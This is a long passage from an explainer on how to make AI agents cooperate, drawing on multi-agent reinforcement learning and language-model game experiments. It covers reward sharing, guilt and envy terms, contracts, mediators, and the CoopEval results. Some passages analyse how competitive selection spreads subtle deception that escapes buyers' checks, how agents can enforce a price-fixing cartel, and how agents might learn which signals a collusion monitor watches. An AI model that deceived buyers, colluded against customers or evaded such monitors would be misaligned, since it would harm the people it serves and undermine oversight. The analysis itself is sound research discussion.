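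| Two cooperators and a defector | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 | 6 |

A developer will copy the defector with 10 points if they select the best individual, but the three cooperators if they select the best team.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a related theory about people, that repeated interaction and rivalry between groups support cooperation much better together than either does alone. They had six copies of a small model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves named "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting an answer. In the first condition, there were no teams and every agent played every other agent. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only their rivals. In the third, they played both teammates and rivals. Results for first encounters include only the opening move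 of each match, when agents didn't know whom they faced.

| Model | Cooperation measured | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | Overall | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | First encounters | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | Overall | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | First encounters | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | Overall | 50% | 59% | 55% |
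| Cogito 14B | First encounters | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 clearly cooperated most overall when they had both teammates and rivals. The rise in cooperation in first encounters is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Cogito didn't follow this pattern, and it also scored worst on questions about how the game worked.

The increase may have come from the agents' instructions rather than from rivalry. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, while those with teammates and rivals were told to get the highest group and personal score. The second instruction alone makes teammates' payoffs count toward an agent's goal. It might even explain the behavior in first encounters, since an unknown opponent was a teammate in 6 of the 15 matches. Separating the two causes would have required a team with the same goal and no rivals.

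The higher cooperation came mainly from matches between teammates, so it gives outsiders little reason to expect cooperation. The tournament didn't measure deception, and Tonini and Galke didn't train or select the models. Their result is good evidence against the idea that rivalry always makes agents less cooperative, but it doesn't contradict the findings on deceptive messages.

### Would checking claims change which strategy wins?

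Competition spreads whatever behavior the judge of a contest rewards, so the outcome depends heavily on what the judge can check. The readers in El and Zou's experiment saw two messages but no product description, and the client in the bidding contests never saw the bidders' real costs or deadlines, so neither experiment rewarded honesty as such.

The result in the population of sales agents would have reversed if buyers had done even a little checking. Suppose buyers catch a fraction c of the misleading agents and refuse to buy from them. Those agents then win 0.55 × (1 − c) of their contests, which is less than the honest agents' 50% if c is above 1/11, or about 9%. If buyers catch 20%, misleading agents win 44%, and their ratio to honest ones shrinks by 12% every round. If buyers also remembered who had been caught, a lower catch rate would be enough, because a caught agent would lose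 later contests too.

Customers have to check more answers when accurate work costs more. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking it would need. The agents at the end of the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market, and their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. If each token cost one unit, the accurate agents would do better once the expected fine for an error exceeded 283/0.84, or about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to check about two-thirds of all answers.

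Imperfect checks also affect what kind of deception survives. Some falsehoods are hard to spot. For example, one post from a trained model gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Suppose buyers catch 20% of agents that tell crude falsehoods but only 5% of those that tell subtle ones, and that both kinds would otherwise win 55% of their contests. If agents that are caught lose, the crude agents win 44% of the time and the subtle ones about 52%. Copying the winners would remove the crude agents and spread the subtle ones, so buyers could catch fewer lies each round while more agents were lying to them.

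## How can concern for others be built into an agent's objective?

Checking agents' claims changes which behaviour wins a contest. A developer can also change the agents' objectives by setting w above zero in the formula u_i = p_i + w·p_j. The methods for doing so differ in how much of an agent's self-interest they preserve.

### Paying every agent the group total

Common reward goes furthest. Because it sets w = 1 for everyone, no agent can gain by making the group poorer.

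With a shared reward, however, an agent can't easily tell how much it contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose seven agents each pick about 10 apples a game, with a standard deviation of 3, and agent A finds a route that brings in one more. The extra apple is easier to detect in A's own score than in the group total, which has a standard deviation of about 8 (3 × √7, if the agents' luck is independent). A therefore needs about seven times as many games to detect the improvement from the group total.

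Agents that do nothing also receive the common reward. If A stands still while the other six collect many apples, A's next update makes standing still more likely. This is called the lazy agent problem. Unlike a free-rider, A has a reason to work, because its apples would raise the total it receives. It fails to learn this because the others' work hides the effect of its own.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, add two practical objections to training agents on a group reward. The designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy. Agents trained this way also adapt to their particular teammates, so they may do badly with agents they haven't trained with.

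### A target for the split

Social value orientation, which earlier described w as an angle, can also serve as a training method. Guo and colleagues measure how rewards are actually split and penalise the agent for missing a target:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U_i = r_i − m·|θ* − θ|

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, θ* is the target angle and m is the strength of the penalty. An agent that earns 6 while the others average 2 has an angle of about 18°. A target of 45° favors equal rewards for everyone, and a target of 90° favors the others earning everything. The table shows the group's return at each target.

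| Environment | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

Returns mostly rise with the target angle, but a target for how rewards are split is different from a weight on other agents' payoffs. The penalty is the same whether agents share large rewards equally or small ones. This is probably why agents with a target of 45° did no better than those with 0° in Harvest: Open, where a group that has ruined its food supply by eating every apple has also divided its rewards equally.

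Guo and colleagues call the 0° setting individualistic, but it gives the agent a competitive motive because the penalty shrinks when the others earn less. That could explain why these agents did worse in three of the environments than agents trained only on their own points (6 compared with 232 in Mushrooms, for example).

At 90°, some agents in the Harvest games deliberately left so many apples for others to pick that the total return fell. In Harvest: Open, the 90° agents left about 14 more apples on the map than common-reward agents did, and their return was much lower.

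### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues started from a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1))·Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1))·Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. The α term is a simple model of envy: it lowers the agent's utility when others earn more than it does. The β term models guilt by lowering the agent's utility when it earns more than others.

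Consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in which the agents' objectives include only guilt, with weight β, besides their own payoffs. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 5 − 5β by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so cooperating is better when β is above 0.4. Against a defector, it still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, which makes the game a stag hunt.

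Rewards in a video game arrive at different moments, so if agents compared only their current rewards, whoever had just picked an apple would look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards count for less over time. They tested groups of five agents in versions of Clean Up and Harvest where an agent could also fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

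Guilt worked well in Clean Up, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, since fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined others when they overharvested, though the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

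Much of the effect comes from timing. The damage from overharvesting appears long after an agent collects the extra apples, so a learner struggles to connect the two, but guilt or a fine follows almost immediately. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up, it no longer helped.

Envy also makes an agent's objective competitive when the agent falls behind. With two agents, the formula gives w = −α/(1 + α) for the one that is behind and w = β/(1 − β) for the one that is ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which give weights of about −0.83 and +0.05. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, even though they gained nothing. A developer who adds envy to protect a shared resource may therefore also get agents that destroy what others have.

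Guilty agents have the opposite weakness, because selfish partners can exploit them. In Clean Up, cooperation required most of the group to have guilt.

### How much can an agent keep for itself?

None of this says how large w has to be. Willis and colleagues answer that question with reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

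r'_i = s·r_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1))·Σ r_j

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each keeps a share s of its own payoff and passes the rest to the other. If B cooperates, A gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, since B then has nothing to pass on. Cooperating is at least as good for A when s ≤ 0.6. If B defects, A gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when s ≤ 0.8. Both conditions hold when s ≤ 0.6.

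The stricter condition sets the limit, so each agent can keep at most 60% of its reward. At exactly 60%, A is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when B cooperates, and below that, cooperation is dominant. Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level of the game. An agent that keeps 60% and passes on 40% gives its partner's payoff a relative weight of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, the same value of w at which the agents cooperated in a single round earlier. Agents can therefore cooperate without full altruism or the equal weight that common reward imposes.

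The share of its reward that an agent can keep while still having a reason to cooperate usually falls as the group grows. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, a defector gains 1 for itself, while a cooperator gives the others 3 to split equally. Two agents can keep 75% each and three can keep 60%. By the same calculation, ten could keep only 25%. In all three cases, each agent gives every other agent's reward 1/3 as much weight as its own, but an agent in a larger group must share with more partners. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, and each shares only with the agent whose choices affect it, three agents can again keep 75% each.

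Reward exchange also gives self-interested developers a reason to take part, because their agents receive something in return, whereas they may have no reason to adopt a built-in weight on others. But exchange requires a reward that all sides value equally and an agreement they can't break.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the limit for games too complex to solve on paper. The researchers first trained selfish agents, adding one at a time until there were seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four maintained good harvests without sharing rewards, but groups of five or more stripped the map. The researchers then lowered s step by step to find the largest value at which the total reward was not clearly worse than the best they measured.

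The limit was between 29% and 33% in Commons Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 29% of its reward gives each other agent's payoff about 0.4 times the weight of its own, and one that keeps 25% gives it 0.5 times the weight. In both games, agents trained at the estimated limit did better than agents trained on a team reward, although the estimates come from only five training runs per setting.

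In one recorded Clean Up group, before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to pick them. Afterwards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If the other six picked equal amounts and everyone kept 25%, the cleaner would receive 75% of one agent's harvest, compared with 87.5% for each harvester. If the agents cared about each other but transferred nothing, the cleaner would receive no apples.

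Sharing didn't make the agents good at coordinating, though. In Commons Harvest, the seven cooperative agents together earned less than a single agent had earned alone, so they would all have been better off if six had stayed out of the way.

Guo and colleagues tried reward exchange in their own environments. In their results, w is the weight an agent gives to each of the other agents' rewards, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward).

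| Environment | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The results from Coins fit the theory well. Taking the partner's coin is worth 1 − 2w to the taker, which reaches zero at w = 0.5. At w = 0.25, it is still worth half a point, but a coin of the taker's own colour is worth more, which may be why behaviour had already improved.

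The credit assignment and lazy agent problems would explain why agents in Clean Up did better at a weight of 0.5 than under common reward. In Gift Refinement, where agents improve tokens by giving them away, any reduction from full sharing made them do worse. Agents in Harvest: Open also needed common reward here, while Willis and colleagues found a weight of about 0.4 sufficient in their version. The maps and training procedures differed, so a weight that works in one environment may be too low in a similar one.

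Low returns don't always come from selfishness. In a mushroom-eating game, Willis and colleagues found that reward exchange didn't help, because the mushrooms that benefited everyone were already the best choice for a self-interested agent. Agents trained without gradually introduced partners failed to learn this because the benefit arrived much later. In such a case, raising w would not address the cause of the low returns.

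### Learning the reward from good and bad outcomes

Designers may recognise a good outcome but struggle to write a reward that produces it. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) inferred the reward from ranked examples. Two agents moved at random around a small grid with 16 apples for 500 episodes, and some apples disappeared halfway through each episode. The researchers ranked the episodes by how well the group withstood the loss, using consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time agents went without food. They fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to higher-ranked episodes, then trained new agents on that reward plus their own consumption.

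In tests with new kinds of disruption, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, and they ate more in total than agents trained on consumption alone. In a larger grid with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, while agents trained on consumption alone ate it in 25 of 50.

The mixture mattered because some agents trained only on the inferred reward scored well on resilience by eating very little. The successful version was the best of 27 and relied on six features the researchers chose by hand, such as the distance to the nearest apple. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues didn't compare it with reward exchange, so it is unclear whether learning the reward works better than choosing a reasonable w.

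### Cooperating on condition

An agent with a fixed positive w keeps giving weight to a partner that exploits it. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a reciprocating agent to teach a selfish learner not to take the agent's coins. That agent avoids the problem by switching, in effect, between w = 1 and w = 0.

They built it from the two kinds of policy they had already trained, a cooperative one that maximised the sum of both scores and a defecting one that maximised its own. The finished agent starts with the cooperative policy and then follows these steps:

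1. It compares each of its partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made.
2. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The partner's average gain from the move it actually made goes on an account as a debit.
3. When the account passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough to cost the partner more than the debit multiplied by a factor α, which is greater than 1. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

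Suppose the debit in the Coin Game reaches 4 and α is 2, so the partner must lose more than 8. The partner earns 0.5 less per coin under mutual grabbing than under cooperation, so the agent has to defect for more than 16 coins. A higher threshold tolerates more errors in the simulations but lets the partner cheat more before the agent responds. A higher α deters cheating better but makes false alarms more harmful.

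Judging moves by their consequences was essential. A rival design based on grim trigger mistook harmless variations for defection, and two copies of it scored 2 points each, no better than two defectors. Two copies of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent scored 63 each, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, their agent scored 16 points less than it would have by always defecting, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less.

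The method has been tested only with two players, and it needs a way to simulate the game. It also assumes that both sides agree on what cooperation is. If two cooperative arrangements divide the gains differently, each agent could mistake the other's arrangement for cheating. A persistent defector can exploit the agent again each time the agent returns to cooperation. To counter this, the researchers suggest raising α after every punishment.

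Badjatiya and colleagues kept the agents' rewards entirely selfish but changed how the agents learn. During training, each agent also estimates the reward it would get if the last round's moves were repeated for several steps. An exploited agent expects more exploitation and quickly defects, which ends the exploiter's advantage. Once one-sided exploitation is rare, the agents mostly either both cooperate or both defect, and they get higher rewards when both cooperate.

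### Instructions, fine-tuning and written principles

The easiest way to make a language model consider others is to tell it to in the prompt. Such instructions made a large difference in the large-group experiments described earlier, but the next user can write a different prompt. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, changes what the model does by default.

Developers usually teach a model values by fine-tuning it on people's choices between answers, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), instead defined the values explicitly in the reward and trained a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was utilitarian, based on an action's consequences, and another was deontological, based on the action itself.

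The difference matters when the partner is selfish. With the payoffs used here, an agent rewarded for the pair's total does better by cooperating even with a partner that always defects, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. Suppose the agent is instead rewarded for its own payoff, minus a penalty for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. A penalty above 2 removes the gain from betraying a cooperator but leaves the agent free to defect against a defector. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. A rule against defecting that applies only when the partner has cooperated could avoid some of that exploitation.

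Tennant and colleagues report that fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) disputes how much this proves, because the training was long and the test games resembled the original. A model might have learned to pick whichever option looks like cooperation without weighing its partner's payoff. Games in which the cooperative-looking option hurts the partner would help to distinguish this habit from concern for the partner.

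*MoralReason* also objects that such training rewards the choice and ignores the reasoning behind it, and its own method trains both. The utilitarian and deontological versions changed the model's answers in unfamiliar moral scenarios, but training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. Judging a written scenario is easier than dealing with a partner that retaliates or lies, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would behave with new partners.

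*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which GPT-4o learned from examples of the desired choice. The researchers calculated the best moves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma for two kinds of agent. One was purely self-interested. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also considers what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. If k is the weight on that question, the usual formula is

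u = (1 − k)·p(x, y) + k·p(x, x)

where p(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y. In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 4k and cooperating is worth 3, so this agent cooperates once k is above 1/2. It does so without giving its partner's payoff any weight, which shows that concern for others isn't the only objective that produces cooperation.

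The same idea also works as a written principle, which helped the agents in GovSim make their shared resource last longer. The three-line protocol that greatly increased sharing between agents suggests that a principle helps more when it names the action required. Both texts were in the prompt, but developers can instead train a principle into a model, for example by context distillation, which teaches a model to behave without a text as it would with it. These results don't show that a model would keep to a trained-in principle during hard bargaining or when a partner argues against it.

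Training can also carry over too well, which is one possible explanation for the agents that gave up their own tasks in July 2026.

### Whose welfare, and by what measure?

Every one of these methods needs a list of those whose payoffs count. The three water sellers described earlier show what happens when the list is too short. Their cartel raised each seller's weekly profit by $42 and made the remaining customers pay $132 more. Suppose each seller also gives customers' money a weight of v. If it gives the other sellers no weight, it rejects the cartel whenever v is above 42/132, or about 0.32. If it values the other sellers' profits as much as its own, the cartel is worth 126 to it, and v has to be above 126/132, or about 0.95. (Counting the customers who stopped buying would lower both figures a little.)

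Making agents care more about one another can therefore leave people worse protected, unless the weight on people, v, rises too. A modest v is enough to prevent actions that hurt people far more than they benefit the agents. It does little to prevent schemes that move money from people to agents, because people's loss is hardly larger than the agents' gain.

Adding up agents' payoffs also gives more influence to whoever runs more agents. A company running 100 copies of an agent would count 100 times and a person with one agent would count once, even though all 100 copies may serve the same interest. Counting each principal (the person or organization an agent acts for) once would fix this, but it would still leave out customers and bystanders, who often have no agent.

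How an agent's objective combines the players' payoffs matters as much as whose payoffs it includes. Willis and colleagues use the sum of payoffs, but note that the prisoner's dilemma no longer meets their definition of a social dilemma if welfare means the payoff of the worst-off player. When the other player defects, cooperating raises the total payoff from 2 to 5 but lowers the worse-off player's payoff from 1 to 0, so an agent that maximizes the lowest payoff would defect. Lerer and Peysakhovich also define cooperation by the sum, but acknowledge that people also care about fairness and social norms.

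Adding agents' rewards together requires measuring them in the same units. If the coding agents sharing a machine each count finished tasks, an agent that weights B's reward equally with its own (w = 1) splits the night's machine time evenly. If B's developer instead reports every task as 10 points, the same agent gives B most of the time. A cooperative objective therefore gives others a reason to exaggerate their needs, whereas a self-interested agent would ignore the exaggeration.

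Most of the experiments in this section can't show whether cooperative agents would avoid harming outsiders, because everyone affected by the agents' choices was also a player. A more useful test would include a person who has no move in the game and loses money when the agents cooperate. Varying the loss would show how large it must be before the agents stop cooperating.

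## Can rules and contracts make self-interested agents cooperate?

A developer can give its own agents a positive w, but not other people's. The alternative is to leave every agent's objective alone and change what it earns from its choices, through a rule, a contract or the threat of losing partners. *CoopEval* compared several ways of doing this. It told each language model to maximise its own points and looked at which methods still led to cooperation.

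### What a penalty changes

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 2.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the penalty is f, A gets 5 − f by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so cooperating is better when the penalty is above 2. Against a defector, A gets f by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when the penalty is above 1. A purely self-interested agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does if the penalty is above 2, even in a single round.

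Both agents also have a reason to sign, because without a contract they would both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. But an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway would rather not sign, since it could then defect and get 5.

Getting a competitive agent to sign a contract is harder than getting it to cooperate under one. Suppose A maximises its own payoff minus B's. A penalty paid to B counts twice against A, because it lowers A's payoff and raises B's, so any penalty above 2.5 makes A cooperate. But A gains nothing by signing, because its objective is zero both when the two agents cooperate under the contract (3 − 3) and when they defect without one (1 − 1). An operator could impose the penalty on such an agent, but a voluntary contract might never take effect.

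### Four games and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* uses four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- The public goods game has three players and a pool that grows by half.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 4 against a 5 earns 6, so self-interested players undercut each other down to 2.
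- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. A partner who keeps the returns on the larger investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The researchers added one mechanism at a time to each game. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. As in the repeated games described earlier, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation the better choice. If retaliation is permanent, the minimum patience needed for cooperation is 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 for the partner in the trust game. These thresholds are all well below the 0.8 chance of another round.

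Under a reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but can see how their new partner has behaved. An agent that defects may later meet a partner who has seen its record and defects in return. But punishing a known defector puts a defection on the punisher's own record. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, so players can tell whether a past defection was punishment or cheating.

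A mediator is a program that chooses actions for players who delegate to it, and players know its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best choice. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself. If the mediator instead cooperated for a lone delegator, the plan would fail because A could get 5 by defecting while B delegated.

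The contracts work like the penalty above, but they can also reward an action, and they take effect only if every player signs. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which one to use.

All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although for reputation the strongest version of this result requires the fuller records. None of them rules out the equilibrium in which everyone defects and nobody signs or delegates.

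### Do contracts and mediators work best?

Six models played each other in every combination, three times each. The table shows scores averaged over the four games, where 0 is what a player would get if everyone defected and 100 is what it would get if everyone cooperated.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller records | Mediator | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
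| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 15 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 9 | 85 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 28 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 58 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 | 70 | 80 |

Contracts and mediators have an advantage on average, but most of it comes from two games. The next table gives the average for all six models on the same scale.

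| Game | Repetition | Mediator | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 77 | 83 | 84 |
| Public goods | 33 | 47 | 88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 36 | 67 | 71 |
| Trust | 89 | 81 | 78 |

Repetition did best in the trust game and nearly as well as the other mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts did by far the best in the public goods game, probably because a player who punishes a defector by not contributing also hurts the third player, while a contract payment can target the defector.

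Mediators helped the four stronger models much more than they helped GPT-4o, which sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts require less of a model once everyone has signed, because cooperating then has the higher payoff.

A contract can also produce cooperation but distribute the gains badly. Scores above 100 are possible because some players collected payments from others. In the public goods game, the groups earned 1.44 points per player out of a possible 1.5, but Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's figure has a large margin of error (0.62), but the researchers also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

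Reputation was the clear disappointment. Fuller records lowered the average score from 32 to 23, when they should have raised it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the score fell from 54 to 32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though cooperation should become more attractive when future rounds are more likely. The models weren't responding to the incentive that is supposed to make reputation work, and long histories may have confused them.

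The researchers then simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns the most. Without a mechanism, the average score fell to 2. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100, so contracts lost their advantage over repetition once the weaker models had lost most of their users. The same pressure that spread misleading sales pitches can spread cooperation if the rules reward it. But the simulation only moved users among six existing models and didn't train any of them to look for loopholes.

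### Choosing partners and punishing them

Earlier experiments tested whether reinforcement-learning agents could enforce cooperation among themselves. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents chose a partner for each round of a prisoner's dilemma after seeing every other agent's last move. Each agent learned only from its own points. When agents were paired at random instead, they learned to defect and never stopped.

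Agents that could choose their partners eventually learned to cooperate. They first defected, then learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. This made cooperators popular partners, so cooperating became beneficial when two of them met. Other agents learned to retaliate against exploiters, and after about 15,000 training episodes most agents were playing something close to tit for tat.

But others were less likely to choose an agent that had just punished a defector, because its last move appeared as a defection. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most in the later stages, while relying on the others to keep exploiters in check. This is called second-order free-riding, where everyone benefits from enforcement but each agent would prefer somebody else to do it.

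Dasgupta and Musolesi ran into the same problem with explicit punishment. Their agents could pay 10 points to take 3 from another agent. When punishing a defector earned back 7 points, for a net loss of 3, no population learned to cooperate, even if agents could see reputations and choose partners. When it earned back 12, for a net gain of 2, every population did. (The contrast with the earlier result may partly reflect shorter training. These agents had 2,000 episodes, which the researchers judged sufficient, while mutual cooperation became the most common outcome for Anastassacos and colleagues only after about 10,000.)

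Such a bounty needs someone to pay it and someone to decide who deserved punishment. The simulation handled both automatically, and its reputations were always complete and accurate. Agents cooperated most when both partners and bystanders could punish, but these populations earned the least in total because they also kept punishing cooperators.

Language models use sanctions quite differently from people. In the fifteen-round public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could join a group whose members could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. In the original human experiment, about 93% of people had joined that group by the end, and they punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o joined it more than 97% of the time but almost never punished. The free-riding o1-mini joined only 28% of the time, while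 o3-mini at medium effort always joined but contributed only about half its tokens.

Punishment may not make language-model agents cooperate more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by roughly 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents, at every model size tested. Agents that contributed more were punished more, which is the reverse of what a group needs to sustain cooperation. This suggests that designers should test a human institution on agents before relying on it.

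### Who enforces the contract?

In *CoopEval*, the game software records every move and makes every payment, so no agent can refuse to pay. Outside a game, somebody has to monitor the agents and enforce payment. The simplest arrangement is for both agents to leave a deposit with the platform they use. If one defects, the platform gives its deposit to the other. This works only if the agents trust the platform and it can identify defectors.

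Checks are rarely perfect. Suppose the platform detects a defection with probability q and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability e. In the example above, the penalty then has to satisfy

(q − e)·f > 2

If the platform catches half of all defections and wrongly accuses one cooperator in ten, the penalty f must be above 5. If it accuses cooperators as often as defectors, no penalty works. This seriously limits the use of penalties in tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as whether a research agent shared everything it found or whether a vending agent invented a quote.

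The contract is also worth having only if monitoring costs less than 4 a round, because it raises the pair's total from 2 to 6. To reduce that cost, the platform can check fewer rounds and charge a larger penalty, but each agent must have enough money to pay it. If the platform checks a quarter of rounds and makes no mistakes, each agent needs a deposit of more than 8.

Reputation and partner choice don't need a platform to collect penalties, but they need stable identities. An agent that can return under a new name after every defection gets 5 a round from partners who trust newcomers, compared with 3 for an honest agent. A fee of more than 2 for each new name would remove the advantage, and an honest newcomer would pay it only once. An owner with many copies of an agent can also have them build up good records by cooperating with one another. The copies could also outvote everyone else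 when players choose a contract. The requirement that all players sign protects the others from a bad contract but lets a single agent block a good one.

### The same contract can hold a cartel together

These mechanisms can sustain cooperation in a cartel just as they can in a community, and *CoopEval* warns about collusion. In the water cartel described earlier, a seller could gain about $102 in a week by undercutting the others. A penalty of that size would remove the temptation to cheat, however impatient the sellers were. Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, but a program that holds the sellers' deposits could enforce one whether or not it was legal.

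One safeguard is to require consent from everyone a contract would harm. The water cartel cost customers more than it gained the sellers, so the sellers couldn't have compensated the customers and still profited. If customers had to sign too, the contract would fail. In practice, hundreds of customers can't vote on every contract between sellers, so someone has to act for them.

Software could do part of that job. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proposal by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which one program monitors a market for signs of collusion between language models and another raises the penalties step by step. Penalties also escalated in Ostrom's lasting communities, but here the enforcer is outside the group and protects people the group would otherwise exploit. Such a system needs stronger evidence of collusion than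 matching prices, and the agents have an incentive to learn which signals it monitors.

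## Does a cooperative agent become less useful?

Penalties and contracts can restrain a selfish agent without making it care about others. If developers build in concern for others, whoever pays for the agent may also bear the cost of that concern. A single purchase illustrates how this could happen.

### Buying a used car

Suppose an agent is buying a used car for Maria, who would pay up to $9,000 for it. The agent doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, but every price from $6,000 to $9,000 is equally likely. The agent makes one offer, and the seller either takes it or keeps the car.

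A cooperative agent could cost Maria money in three ways. It might do worse at its task because it won't use a profitable trick, such as claiming that another dealer has offered the same model for $7,000. It might be easy to exploit, believing the seller and raising its offer when he says another buyer is coming at four o'clock with $8,800 in cash. Or it might be disloyal and pay the seller extra because he has a hospital bill.

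These losses come from three different traits, so their total isn't the price of making an agent nice. Refusing the trick depends on the agent's honesty, believing the four o'clock buyer depends on its judgement, and helping with the hospital bill depends on w, the weight it puts on the other side's payoff. An agent's honesty doesn't determine how easily it can be fooled.

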